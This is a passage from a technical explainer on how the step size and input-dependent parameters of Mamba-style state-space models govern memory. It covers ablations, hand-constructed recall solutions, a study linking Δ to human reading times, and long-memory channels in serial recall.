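But β also controls how much is erased. For a key of length 1, looking up k_t right after the update gives α_t (1 − β_t) times what was stored under that key, plus β_t v_t. Anything stored under a key orthogonal to k_t shrinks only by a factor of α_t. With α = 1 and β = 1, the layer completely replaces what was stored under k_t and leaves anything under orthogonal keys unchanged. A plot of α would show perfect retention at that token, although the old entry is gone. Measuring how much of an earlier token survives therefore requires tracking the later keys as well, and no running total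 can replace that.

Yang and colleagues tested models with 1.3 billion parameters on finding a number hidden in a long text. At about 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet scored 92.2%, Mamba-2 scored 56.2%, and an earlier DeltaNet that has β but no decay scored 18.6%. On the easier task of finding a pass key at 8,000 tokens, however, the DeltaNet without decay did best, with 98.8% against 91.8% for Gated DeltaNet and 30.4% for Mamba-2.

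Mamba-3 keeps the uniform decay and adds a rotation. Leaving aside its second write of the previous token, the update is

h_t = exp(Δ_t A_t) R_t h_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t x_t

where R_t turns pairs of modes by angles Δ_t θ_t, and the layer computes θ_t from the token. Parity now becomes easy, since half a turn at each 1 flips the sign. With the rotation Mamba-3 reached 100% on parity in Lahoti and colleagues' tests, on a scale where guessing scores about 0, and without it 2.3%.

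A high Δ in Mamba-3 can therefore mean a larger rotation as well as more forgetting and a stronger write. The decay factor still gives the magnitude of what remains of an earlier write, but a later read projection has to match the rotated write. Lahoti and colleagues implement this by applying the accumulated rotations to B and C instead of the state, so the raw B and C projections of two distant tokens may be similar and still not match after rotation.

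They also normalize B and C before adding a learned bias, which leaves a token less room to strengthen its write by increasing the length of B. They make A depend on the token by default, so two tokens with the same Δ can erase different amounts even in the same head, and computing retention requires the product Δ_t A_t at each token.

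## Training and constructing models with some parameters held fixed

To find out what Δ, B and C are needed for, researchers can train a model in which one of them is learned but stays the same at every token, and compare it with the full model. They can also set all the weights by hand and prove that the resulting model solves a task. The proof shows that a solution exists, but training may find a different one or none.

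### Selective copying and induction

Gu and Dao motivated Mamba's design with two artificial tasks, one of which was selective copying. In the older copying task, a model reads some data tokens and repeats them after a fixed delay. Selective copying scatters the data tokens at random among noise tokens, and the model has to repeat only the data, in order. Gu and Dao used sequences of 4,096 tokens, 16 of which were data tokens.

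If Δ, B and C are constant, token j contributes to the output at token t with weight C exp(AΔ(t − j)) ΔB, which depends only on the distance t − j. This is enough for ordinary copying, where the delay is fixed and the layer can learn weights that peak at it. In selective copying, the distance to the data token changes from sequence to sequence, so weights that pick out a data token in one sequence pick out noise in another. Replacing the noise with zeros would not help, because the gaps between data tokens would still vary.

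A token-dependent step size can make the state evolve almost as if the data tokens were adjacent. This happens when Δ is near 0 at the noise tokens between them, because the accumulated step size then grows mainly at the data tokens.

Gu and Dao trained two-layer models that combined different inner layers with different blocks. S4 is the earlier state-space layer with constant parameters, Hyena is a long convolution with fixed weights, and H3 is an older block with output gates. The table gives accuracy in percent.

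| Inner layer | No output gate | H3 block | Mamba block |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 (constant Δ, B and C) | 18.3 | 57.0 | 56.4 |
| Hyena | not reported | 30.1 | 28.4 |
| Mamba's layer (token-dependent Δ, B and C) | 97.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

Output gates help the S4 layer considerably, but they can't change the spacing in the state. Making Δ, B and C depend on the token nearly solves the task without any gate. Since this comparison changes all three together, it doesn't show that Δ is responsible for the skipping.

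In the induction task, a model must predict the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. After seeing "Harry Potter", for example, it should predict "Potter" at the next "Harry". Gu and Dao trained models on sequences of 256 tokens and tested them on up to 1,048,576, and Mamba made no errors at any length. H3, whose state-space parameters are constant, also scored 100% at 256 tokens, but fell to 80.9% at 512 and to 7.4% at the longest length, close to the accuracy of guessing among 16 tokens. Constant parameters were therefore enough to solve induction at the training length, in a block that also has gates and a short convolution, but H3's solution did not carry over to longer sequences.

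### Token dependence in a language model

Gu and Dao also trained language models of about 370 million parameters on 7 billion tokens, varying which parameters depended on the token. The fifth row below comes from a separate experiment that varied the width of the projection for Δ, with the same full model as its end point.

| Δ | B | C | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | constant | constant | 10.93 |
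| constant | token-dependent | constant | 10.15 |
| constant | constant | token-dependent | 9.98 |
| token-dependent | constant | constant | 9.81 |
| constant | token-dependent | token-dependent | 9.12 |
| token-dependent | token-dependent | token-dependent | 8.71 |

They call Δ the most important of the three parameters, and it does bring the largest gain when added alone. But it clearly matters less once B and C can vary. Making Δ constant in the full model reduces the gain by 0.41, while making B and C constant reduces it by 1.10. This compares one parameter with two, and there are no results for making only B or only C constant. The gains also overlap, since Δ alone brings 1.12 and B and C together bring 1.81, but all three bring only 2.22. B and C can apparently supply some of what Δ contributes.

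Making B and C token-dependent helps most when each channel has many modes. Going from 1 mode per channel to 16 improves perplexity from 9.88 to 9.81 when both are constant, and from 9.73 to 8.71 when both are token-dependent. This makes sense because under a constant B, every mode of a channel receives the same input up to a constant factor, and the modes differ only in how fast they decay. A token-dependent B can put different tokens into different modes.

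In the same experiments, perplexity falls from 9.12 to 8.97 when all the step sizes depend on the token through a single number, and to 8.71 when they depend on it through 64 numbers. More than half of the benefit of a token-dependent Δ therefore comes from a signal with more than one dimension. The common practice of averaging Δ over channels would hide much of that signal.

These 2023 results are dated, because they describe small models of the first Mamba design and later designs changed how the layer computes all three parameters. *TIDES* (2026) reports an ablation in which token-dependent B and C add significant expressivity to a model that reserves the step size for the real time between observations.

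### How the step size counteracts decay

Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, worked out how a token-dependent Δ can improve memory. They measure memory by the derivative of the state at token t with respect to an earlier input x_j. With constant parameters, this derivative shrinks exponentially with the number of tokens between j and t. In Mamba, it depends instead on the accumulated step size, which can stay small over a long stretch of text.

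If the sum of |A|Δ over all tokens never exceeds some number c, at least a fraction e^(−c) of every write survives, however long the sequence. But softplus never returns exactly 0, so a layer that computes Δ from one of finitely many tokens has a smallest step size above 0, and the sum grows without limit on an endless text. In practice, the limit c can therefore hold only up to some length. Huang and colleagues' lower bound on the derivative also leaves out the effect of x_j on older content. Changing x_j changes Δ_j, which changes how much of that content survives, and this could cancel part of the direct effect.

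A layer with a tiny constant Δ keeps all its inputs equally well, including those it should drop. Huang and colleagues tested this with a task in which the model must output the fifth token of a sequence at every later position. They used single layers without convolution or output gate, on sequences of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 128. When each token also carried its position, Mamba's layer scored 100% and the layer with constant parameters scored 8%. Without positions, Mamba's layer also scored 8%, because nothing in a random token marks it as the fifth. The constant layer did better on shorter sequences. With 8 channels and position information, it scored 99% on sequences of 10 tokens but less than half that on sequences of 20.

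In the Mamba layers that solved the task, most decay factors were below 0.05 before the target position and above 0.95 from there on. Under the one-mode reading, this pattern means that the layer resets its state and then retains it. The match with the theory is good evidence that these layers use Δ for timing, but the evidence is observational, because Huang and colleagues did not change Δ in a trained layer, and the constant-Δ layer they used for comparison also had constant B and C.

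### Recall with a constant step size

In multi-query associative recall, a model reads key-value pairs, then receives the keys again in a different order, mixed with noise, and must output the value for each. A single Mamba layer has to store each value under its key, but the two arrive as separate tokens, and the layer computes B without access to the state. The short convolution solves this problem by mixing the key into the value token's vector before the layer computes B.

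Huang and colleagues prove that a one-layer Mamba without an output gate can solve the task in this way. Take two keys P and Q, two values u and w, and the sequence P u Q w u Q, where the second u is noise and the last token asks for the value of Q. There are four channels, one for each token type. The embedding puts a 2 in a key's channel and a 1 in a value's channel. The convolution then computes

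x̂_t = ReLU(x_(t-1) + 2x_t − 1)

in each channel, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The state has one mode for each key. A is 0, so nothing decays, Δ is 1 at every token, and B_t and C_t both equal the key part of x̂_t.

| Token | x̂ in channels P, Q, u, w | Δ | B and C for modes P, Q | Mode P afterwards | Mode Q afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 3, 0 | 9, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
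| u | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 10, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Q | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 3 | 10, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 9, 0, 0 |
| w | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 10, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 10, 0, 1 |
| u (noise) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 10, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 10, 0, 1 |
| Q (query) | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 3 | 10, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 19, 0, 1 |

The last two columns list what each mode holds in the four channels. At the first u, the convolved vector contains both P and u, so the layer writes u into the mode for P. At the noise token, the vector contains no key, so B is 0 and the layer writes nothing to the state. At the query, C selects the mode for Q with weight 3, and the layer outputs 0, 57, 0, 3. The final layer compares only the two value channels, where w scores 3 and u scores 0, so the answer is w.

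A plot of Δ for this model is a flat line, so under the one-mode reading every token would count as an equally strong write. A plot of the size of B would also mislead, because B is largest at the keys, where the layer stores only copies of the key, and is just 1 at the first u and at w, where the layer stores the associations.

The construction sets A to 0, which the released code can't do exactly, but with A = −0.0001 and Δ = 1 a write still keeps 99% of its size after 100 tokens. Dividing Δ by 1,000 and multiplying A and B by 1,000 gives the same layer, so the height of the flat Δ line is also uninformative. The real block uses SiLU where the proof uses ReLU, but a suitable scaling of the inputs makes the two nearly equivalent. A second query for the same key could fail, because a noise token right after the first query would enter that key's mode as if it were the key's value.

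Mamba-2 needs fewer modes because it has separate convolutions for x, B and C. In Huang and colleagues' construction, B comes from the previous token, while C and x come from the current one. At w, the layer writes only w into the place for Q, without storing copies of the key. The number of modes then only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of keys, whereas the Mamba-1 construction needs one mode per key. This may help explain why Mamba-2 did far better than Mamba-1 on this task even when both had 16 modes per channel, a result that Dao and Gu found surprising.

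### Recall without token-dependent parameters

Huang and colleagues also prove that a one-layer Mamba block can solve the task when Δ, B and C are all constant. The convolution and the output gate then do the selecting, and the state only sums its inputs.

For the same two keys and two values, this version has a channel for each combination: Pu, Pw, Qu and Qw. The embedding of P puts a 10 in both P channels, and the embedding of u puts a 1 in both u channels. The convolution computes ReLU(10x_(t-1) + x_t − 100). When u follows P, channel Pu receives 100 + 1 − 100 = 1 and every other channel receives 0. Any key or value that follows a value produces 0 in all four channels. Each channel has a single mode with A = 0 and Δ = B = C = 1, so the state is a running sum. After P u Q w u, the state holds a 1 in both Pu and Qw.

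The block computes the output gate from the token before applying the convolution. At the query Q, this gate is about 10 in the two Q channels and 0 in the two P channels, so only the content of Qw passes, and the model answers w.

This block selects by content at every stage of the task, yet plots of Δ, B and C would show three flat lines. Flat parameters in a trained model therefore don't show that the block fails to select. A researcher would also have to check the convolution's output and the output gate. The number of channels this solution needs grows with the number of keys times the logarithm of the vocabulary size, while for Mamba's own layer it grows only with their sum. The solution also requires each value to come right after its key, so that a convolution over two tokens can cover both.

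To test the predicted sizes, Huang and colleagues trained one-layer models on sequences of 100 tokens with 4 to 32 keys and kept the best of seven runs at each size. For all three designs, the predicted widths separated the models that reached 100% accuracy from the others reasonably well. Mamba also failed when it had fewer modes than keys, as its construction implies, while extra modes made little difference to the version with constant parameters. However, Mamba-2 solved the four-key case below the predicted width, and the version with constant parameters trained poorly when the vocabulary of values grew.

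These tests show that training can find a solution at about the predicted size, but not that the trained models use the hand-built solution. Huang and colleagues say that other solutions may exist. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) similarly objects that earlier work deriving bounds from the same lemma did not examine the mechanisms that models learn in practice.

Δ controls what gets erased in a related construction for the induction task, where a token can occur many times and only its latest successor counts. The layer has to erase a token's old successor without changing other tokens' entries. Mamba's step size differs between channels but not between the modes of a channel, so it can't clear a single entry. Huang and colleagues made the step size vary between modes instead of channels. In their construction, Δ is very large for the mode that is about to receive a new successor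 and near 0 for the rest. Trained models with this change did as well as ordinary Mamba or better at every size. Both this construction and the recall construction store pairs of tokens and look them up, but a peak in Δ here means that one entry is being replaced, while Δ stays flat throughout in the recall construction.

### Useful in training and used by the trained model

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, studied small Mamba models trained on recall with 32 key-value pairs and a single query. They corrupted the key in the text so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the convolution's original output at chosen positions by patching, which means replacing an internal value in one run with the value recorded in another. They conclude that the convolution joins key and value and that the state-space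 part only retrieves the result. This broadly agrees with the constructions, but Huang and colleagues' solutions join the pair at the value token, and only one of the trained models moved the key's information there, in its second layer.

Arora and colleagues also trained Mamba models with a shorter convolution or none. Recall failed unless the convolution covered at least two tokens. They repeated the experiments on a task with hierarchical text, in which a key and its value need not be adjacent. Models with the convolution again used it to join each key to its value, but models without it also learned the task, using a two-layer mechanism that resembles the one in Transformers.

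On the hierarchical task, a trained model uses its convolution, although a model trained without one performs just as well. The same can happen with Δ, B and C, since each variant learns its own weights, as in Levy and colleagues' LSTM experiments. A small drop in performance when a parameter is held constant during training therefore doesn't show that the full model makes little use of it, and a large drop shows only that the constrained model didn't learn an equally good substitute.

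Whether training finds a substitute can depend on the learning rate. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, made more than 3,000 training runs on recall and copying. Mamba's accuracy on recall was near zero at most learning rates and near perfect in a narrow range that earlier searches could miss. With careful tuning, a single Mamba layer solved the task, and its core remained robust when they removed the convolution or the gating. Arora and colleagues had also searched over learning rates, but they found that recall fails without the convolution. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) measured the sensitivity to the learning rate directly and still found a large contribution from the convolution when all variants were trained the same way. The dispute isn't settled, but a failed training run is weak evidence that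 a design can't solve a task.

Gu and Dao's ablation shows that a token-dependent Δ is useful in training, and that it brings the largest gain when B and C are constant. It doesn't show how much a trained model relies on changes in Δ when all three parameters depend on the token. For example, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) froze these signals in trained vision models and found that selection occurred mainly in B and C, while Δ behaved much like a fixed schedule.

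## Reading times: the step size word by word

In a trained language model, Δ changes from word to word. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues, 2026) compares these changes with the time people spend on each word of a text.

The hypothesis is that Δ can be interpreted literally, as the time Mamba spends on a token in the continuous-time picture. If training has led Mamba to spend more time on words that require a larger change in memory, then Δ should be large where people read slowly.

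Psycholinguists usually predict reading times from surprisal, which is −log p(word | preceding text) under some language model. Surprisal comes from the model's final output, unlike Δ, which is computed inside a single layer. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024) had already found that Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design, match Transformers at predicting measures of human comprehension. Yamamoto and colleagues asked whether Δ also predicts reading times, and whether it improves predictions that already use surprisal.

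### One number per layer and word

Yamamoto and colleagues used two Mamba-1 models, one with 130 million parameters and 24 layers and one with 2.8 billion parameters and 64 layers. Even the smaller model computes 1,536 step sizes per layer for each token. They averaged the step sizes over the channels. When the tokenizer split a word into several pieces, they kept the largest of the pieces' averages.

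Taking the maximum fits poorly with treating step size as a duration. If the pieces of a word have step sizes of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the maximum is 0.2, but the old state decays over a total of 0.4. Durations add up, so the word's processing time should be the sum. However, a sum would partly measure word length, which already predicts reading time, because long words tend to have more pieces. The maximum avoids that problem, but it measures the largest Δ within the word rather than the total duration.

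### Self-paced reading and eye tracking

The first dataset is *The Natural Stories Corpus* (Futrell, Gibson and colleagues, 2017). It has ten English stories, 10,245 words in all, which the researchers edited to include many rare sentence structures. They recruited 181 native speakers online for self-paced reading, in which dashes hide the text and each key press reveals the next word and hides the previous one. The time between presses is the reading time. The researchers discarded a person's data for a story if the person answered fewer than five of its six comprehension questions correctly, and they dropped times below 100 or above 3,000 milliseconds.

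The second dataset, *OneStop* (Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues, 2025), contains the eye movements of 360 people reading newspaper articles one paragraph at a time. Half saw a question before each paragraph and searched for the answer. Yamamoto and colleagues used the data from the other 180, who read normally, and predicted first-pass time and regression path duration. First-pass time is how long the eyes rest on a word before leaving it for the first time. Regression path duration also includes any looking back before the eyes move on past the word.

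### The regressions

An earlier version of the study, which appeared in Japanese in March 2026 without peer review, describes the procedure for Natural Stories. Yamamoto and colleagues took the logarithm of each reading time, removed differences in the readers' overall speed and averaged what was left for each word. They then used a linear regression to predict this average. A difficult word often also slows the reading of the words after it, so the regression used each predictor's value at the current word and the two words before it.

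They tested the regressions by cross-validation, fitting on nine tenths of the data and measuring the squared error on the remaining tenth, and repeated this 50 times. A layer counted as predictive if adding its Δ reduced the error significantly in a permutation test. They ran these tests first with no other predictors and then with controls for word length, word frequency, the word's position in the story and in the sentence, and GPT-2's surprisal.

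The table gives the later version's results. R² is the share of variance that a regression explains, and the fourth column includes what the controls explain.

| Reading measure | Mamba model | R², best layer alone | R², controls and best layer | Layers that improve on the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced | 130M | 0.18 | 0.54 | 8 of 24 |
| Natural Stories, self-paced | 2.8B | 0.22 | 0.54 | 26 of 64 |
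| OneStop, first pass | 130M | 0.04 | 0.21 | 21 of 24 |
| OneStop, first pass | 2.8B | 0.03 | 0.21 | 61 of 64 |
| OneStop, regression path | 130M | 0.01 | 0.10 | 20 of 24 |
| OneStop, regression path | 2.8B | 0.01 | 0.10 | 42 of 64 |

On Natural Stories, the best layer of the larger model explains slightly more of the variance than GPT-2 surprisal does (0.22 against 0.21). The published abstract therefore calls Δ "a powerful predictor of human reading times", comparable to frequency and surprisal. That comparison somewhat favors Δ, because 0.22 is the best result among 64 layers while surprisal is a single predictor. On OneStop, no layer exceeds 0.04.

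Δ also shares most of its predictive power with the controls. In the earlier version, the controls explain 52% of the variance on Natural Stories, and adding the smaller model's best layer, layer 17, raises this to 53%. Layer 17 reduces the squared error by 1.29 thousandths as the only predictor, but by only 0.06 thousandths when added to the controls. A combination of eight layers reduces it by 0.23 thousandths, about 3% of the variance.

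In both datasets, a single layer adds about 0.01 or less to the R² of the controls. Many of these gains are still statistically significant because thousands of words are enough to detect even a tiny improvement. The number of significant layers depends on details of the analysis. For the smaller model on Natural Stories, it was 14 in the earlier version and 8 in the later one.

The direction of the effect matters more for the hypothesis. If Δ is processing time, a larger Δ should go with slower reading. Layer 17 shows this pattern when it is the only predictor, with positive coefficients for the current word and both preceding words. When the controls are added, the coefficient for the current word turns slightly negative, while those for the preceding words stay positive. In 7 of the 14 layers that improved on the controls in the earlier version, all three coefficients are negative, so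 a larger Δ goes with faster reading. Coefficients are hard to interpret when predictors overlap this much. But some layers have negative coefficients even without controls, and Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledged in the earlier version that this needs further study.

### Peaks at the start of sentences

To find out what Δ responds to, Yamamoto and colleagues correlated each layer's Δ with properties of the words in Natural Stories. In most layers of the smaller model, Δ is high at the first word of a sentence and tends to fall as the sentence goes on. It also rises with syntactic distance, the length of the path between a word and the previous word in the sentence's parse tree. In "the old dog barked", the path from "dog" to "barked" is longer than the path from "old" to "dog" because it leaves the noun phrase and enters the verb phrase.

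They conclude that most layers change much of their state at the start of a sentence or at a large syntactic boundary and preserve it in between. The equations support a weaker claim, because how much a mode loses at a given Δ depends on A. The color scale in their plot of Δ ends at 0.4. At that step size, a mode with A = −1 keeps 67% of its value and a mode with A = −16 keeps 0.2%. If the values of A are similar to the initial ones, even the highest peaks in Δ would nearly erase the fast modes but leave the slow ones mostly intact.

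At the first word of a sentence, the convolution normally still covers the full stop, so the punctuation alone could produce the peak even in the first layer. Yamamoto and colleagues say they don't know how the model learns to raise Δ at these places. They also did not test whether lowering Δ at sentence starts would let more of the previous sentence influence the output.

These peaks are the most visible pattern in Δ, but they contribute little to its correlation with reading times. According to a figure caption in the earlier version, the reading-time analysis left out the first and last words of sentences, so a first word's Δ could affect the predictions only through the spillover terms for the next two words.

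### Layers 16 and 17 and the passkey test

Layers 16 and 17 of the smaller model predict Natural Stories reading times far better on their own than most other layers. Their Δ responds only weakly to sentence starts and syntactic distance, but it falls as the story goes on. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that these layers maintain information about the story as a whole and that people may do something similar.

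Another explanation is that Δ and reading times both drift over the course of a story. People commonly speed up during a self-paced reading session, and in the earlier version the position variables alone had an R² of 0.23, the highest of any single predictor. If Δ also falls over 1,000 words, it would correlate with reading times even if the two were otherwise unrelated. This would explain why layer 17 loses nearly all its predictive power when the controls, which include position, are added to the regression.

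It would also fit the weak results on OneStop, where layers 16 and 17 are not especially predictive. OneStop's paragraphs average about 120 words in the original articles and 97 in the simplified ones, and Berzak and colleagues largely randomized the order of articles. Yamamoto and colleagues speculate instead that self-paced readers must rely on memory when a word depends on distant context, whereas readers in an eye-tracking study can look back. No experiment has separated these explanations.

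To test whether layers 16 and 17 carry information over long distances, Yamamoto and colleagues used passkey retrieval. Each input began with a six-digit number, continued with filler sentences such as "The grass is green" and ended with a request for the number. The inputs were about 600 to 1,000 tokens long, with 1,000 examples at each length. In each run, they disabled the state of one layer by setting its write coefficient to 0 at every token, so the state stayed empty. The convolution, the output gate and the direct path from input to output still worked.

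Accuracy dropped sharply without the state of layer 0, 7, 13, 16 or 17. Without the state of layer 0 or 17, the model never gave the right number, even at 600 tokens. Without the state of layer 16, it was right 10 to 20% of the time at 800 tokens.

This intervention shows that the model needs these layers' states for the task, but not that they store the number. Yamamoto and colleagues warn that the layers may be essential for processing text in general. Removing layer 0's state does as much damage as removing layer 17's, which supports this caution because every later layer's input depends partly on layer 0. A passkey only a few tokens away would be a useful control, because if the model failed on that too, distance would not be the reason.

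The intervention also doesn't establish the role of Δ, because setting the write coefficient to 0 removes everything the layer could have stored, whatever its step sizes. A test of Δ would have to keep the state and change only the step size, for example by raising Δ during the filler to make layer 17 forget.

Yamamoto and colleagues offer the decay rates as further evidence. They plot exp(A), the share of a mode that survives a step of size 1. Across all layers the values cluster near 0, but layers 16 and 17 have more modes near 0.5, which favors longer memory at a given Δ. A mode at 0.5 keeps a share of 0.5^Δ at each token, however, so the length of its memory still depends on the accumulated step size. To keep half of the passkey over 600 tokens, it needs an average Δ of at most 0.0017.

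### Step size and uncertainty

Yamamoto and colleagues also argue that Δ corresponds to uncertainty about the next state. Mamba's update is deterministic: the old state and the current token fix the new state exactly. They therefore add random noise to the continuous-time equation:

dh/dt = A h + B x + w

Here w is Gaussian noise, and q is its strength. A longer step lets more noise enter, although some of it decays before the step ends. For one mode, starting from a known old state, the variance at the end of the step is

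v(Δ) = q (1 − e^(−2|A|Δ)) / (2|A|)

With A = −1 and q = 1, v is 0.048 at Δ = 0.05 and 0.499 at Δ = 3, close to its limit of 0.5. The entropy of the new state measures how spread out its possible values are. It equals half the logarithm of v, summed over the modes, plus a constant, so it rises with Δ. Yamamoto and colleagues connect this with the peaks at sentence starts, where the next word is hard to predict from the words just before it.

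This result depends on knowing the old state exactly. If the noise has been entering all along, the old state already has some variance P, and the new variance is

e^(−2|A|Δ) P + v(Δ)

Over a long text, P approaches q/(2|A|), and at that value the two terms add up to q/(2|A|) whatever Δ is. In the example, a step of 0.05 keeps 0.452 of the old variance of 0.5 and adds 0.048, while a step of 3 keeps 0.001 and adds 0.499. A large step replaces old noise with new noise without making the state more uncertain.

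Yamamoto and colleagues say that the argument does not follow from the original deterministic model. They also distinguish uncertainty about the state after a word from uncertainty about which word comes next, which psycholinguists usually study. The derivation may be useful for a theory of noisy human memory, but it is not evidence that a high Δ in a trained Mamba signals uncertainty.

### Duration or learned gate

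People spend more time on words they find difficult, but each Mamba layer performs one update per token, always with the same number of operations. Δ changes only the values used in that update, so a token with Δ = 3 takes as much computation as one with Δ = 0.05. In Mamba, "processing time" can therefore only mean time in the differential equation from which the update is derived.

*TIDES* argues that Mamba's step size is a learned gate, not a physical interval. The paper deals with data such as medical measurements and satellite images, where the time between observations varies. Some earlier state-space models use this interval as the step size, so their memory decays more over a longer gap. Mamba computes its step size from the input, so a user has to supply the interval as an extra input and hope the model learns how decay should depend on it.

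One of the paper's experiments simulates a row of 40 detectors that light up when a flash hits them and then fade at a speed that depends on which of three zones they are in. A global clock speeds up or slows down the whole process. A layer like Mamba's, with the clock interval as an extra input, fitted the training data well, but at clock speeds outside the training range its decay rates drifted and its error grew sharply. A model that used the real interval as its step size and computed the decay rate from the input stayed accurate.

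The released designs had similar trouble with recordings of worm movements. In training, the experimenters randomly dropped half of the time steps. Mamba, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 did as well as the new model over much of the test range, but when the sampling differed most from training, their accuracy fell from about 0.7 to between 0.4 and 0.6.

These experiments show that Δ doesn't automatically behave like elapsed time, even when the model receives the elapsed time. They have little bearing on reading, because text has no intervals between tokens for Δ to match. *TIDES* makes no claim about language modeling, where it says the gate "plays a different role". Yamamoto and colleagues also describe Δ as a gate, so the two papers agree on how Δ works but disagree on whether describing it in terms of time adds anything. For reading, that depends on whether Δ tracks human effort beyond what word length,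 frequency, position and surprisal predict. So far, Δ from any single layer explains about 1% of the variance beyond those predictors.

### What the average over channels hides

All of these correlations use the mean Δ of a layer, and very different layers can have the same mean. Suppose a layer has 100 channels, each with a mode at A = −1. If Δ is 0.1 in every channel, each mode keeps 90% of its value. If Δ is 0.01 in 97 channels and 3.01 in the other three, the mean is still 0.1, but the modes in the 97 channels keep 99% of their value and those in the other three keep only 5%.

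The mean also gives most weight to channels with large step sizes, although only the product ΔA determines how much a channel forgets. Multiplying one channel's Δ by 10 and dividing its A by 10 leaves its forgetting unchanged. Its writes become ten times larger, but multiplying its D by 10 and dividing its weights in the next linear map by 10 keeps the model's output the same. The channel now counts ten times as much in the mean. Training could produce either version almost equally well as long as Δ is small, because softplus(z) is then close to e^z and raising the bias by 2.3 multiplies Δ by about 10.

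A peak in the mean at the start of a sentence could therefore come from a broad rise across the layer or from a few channels with large step sizes. These two cases would affect memory differently, especially if a few channels specialize in holding early tokens, as the experiments on serial recall suggest. Averaging exp(ΔA) over the modes would put all channels on the same scale, but the distribution of these values would be more informative than any single average. The distribution could also help explain the layers with negative coefficients, because a layer's mean Δ can rise at a word while most of its channels forget less.

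## Serial recall: finding the channels that keep early tokens

People who study a list usually recall its first and last items best, which psychologists call the primacy and recency effects. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (June 2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, found both effects in trained Mamba models and traced the memory of the first items to a minority of channels. They calculated how much each mode keeps from the start of a text to its end, whereas Yamamoto and colleagues had averaged Δ over each layer. Airlangga and colleagues then altered the decay in the channels that kept the most.

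Most of their experiments use Falcon Mamba 7B, a Mamba-1 language model. It has 64 layers, each with 8,192 channels of 16 modes, or 524,288 channels in all (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2024, *Falcon Mamba*). The second model, Mamba 1.4B, has 48 layers.

### The recall task

Each input starts with a list of short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Mike likes Sara". The input then repeats the subject and relation of one statement, and the model must predict the object as the most likely next token. The lists have 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 of these triples. Every word is a single token, so a triple and its full stop take about four tokens, and the lists are about 32 to 512 tokens long. No subject or object occurs twice in a list.

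Airlangga and colleagues generated 50 sequences for each position in the list. Accuracy was high at both ends of the list and dipped in the middle. If the true accuracy at a position is 50%, the standard error with 50 sequences is 7 percentage points, which is small enough to establish a deep dip but not to compare neighboring positions.

In one version of the task, all triples share the same relation, and in the other, each triple has its own. The dip is deeper when the relation is shared, which Airlangga and colleagues link to Δ, as described below. A simpler explanation may be that the second version gives the model an extra cue. If every relation is different, the relation in the query occurs in only one triple, so it helps the model find the answer along with the subject, whereas if they are all "likes", only the subject helps. Recall from the middle could therefore be better in the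 second version even if Δ behaved identically in both.

The primacy effect also appears with quite different prompts. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) used random tokens so that the model could not rely on meaning. They repeated one token, the anchor, at regular intervals and ended the prompt with it. They measured the probability the model assigned to each token that had followed an earlier anchor. Across 5,000 prompts, Falcon3-Mamba, a later version of the same model, favored those near the beginning of the prompt.

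Their second experiment is evidence against a general recency effect. They placed five short episodes, each with a cue, the anchor and a target, 200 random tokens apart. Given one episode's cue and the anchor, Falcon3-Mamba and a 130-million-parameter Mamba retrieved the target less reliably when the episode was near the end. The U shape may therefore depend on the task, while the advantage of early tokens in the Falcon models has some independent support.

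### The test for long-memory channels

To find the channels that could hold the first triple, Airlangga and colleagues ran the model on one input and recorded the decay factors. For each mode, they multiplied the factors from the second token to the last token before the query. The product is the share of the first token's write that survives to the end of the list. It equals exp(A S), where S is the sum of the step sizes over those tokens.

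They then counted the modes in which at least 0.7 survives. They classed a channel as long-memory if more than 70% of its modes meet this threshold, which in Falcon Mamba means at least 12 of the 16 modes.

Suppose a channel has four modes, with rates −1, −2, −3 and −4, and reads a text of five tokens. If the step sizes at tokens 2 to 5 are 0.01, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02, the slowest mode keeps 0.990 × 0.951 × 0.980 × 0.980 = 0.90 of what it wrote at token 1. The step sizes add up to 0.10, so the other modes keep e^(−0.2), e^(−0.3) and e^(−0.4). In a second channel, the step size at token 3 is 0.10 instead of 0.05, which raises the total to 0.15.

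| | A = −1 | A = −2 | A = −3 | A = −4 | Modes at 0.7 or more | Long memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First channel, S = 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 3 of 4 (75%) | yes |
| Second channel, S = 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 2 of 4 (50%) | no |

The second channel no longer qualifies if its step size is slightly larger at a single token, even though its slowest mode keeps almost as much as before.

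The test is strict for a channel that still has its initial rates of −1 to −16. The mode at −12 has to pass, so the accumulated step size can be at most 0.03. That allows an average Δ of just under 0.001 over a list of eight triples, where 0.001 is the bottom of the range in which Gu and Dao initialize it. It allows about 0.00006 over 128 triples. The product can only fall as the text gets longer, so a channel that passes on a short list may fail on a long one. Airlangga and colleagues find that the threshold must be lowered for longer lists.

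*Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) uses the same product to explain why Mamba loses precise details over very long inputs. If every token removes at least a share ε of the state, at most (1 − ε)^n remains after n tokens. With ε = 0.001, the remaining share falls below 0.7 after 357 tokens. A channel that the test classifies as long-memory has a much smaller ε than most channels, at least on the test text.

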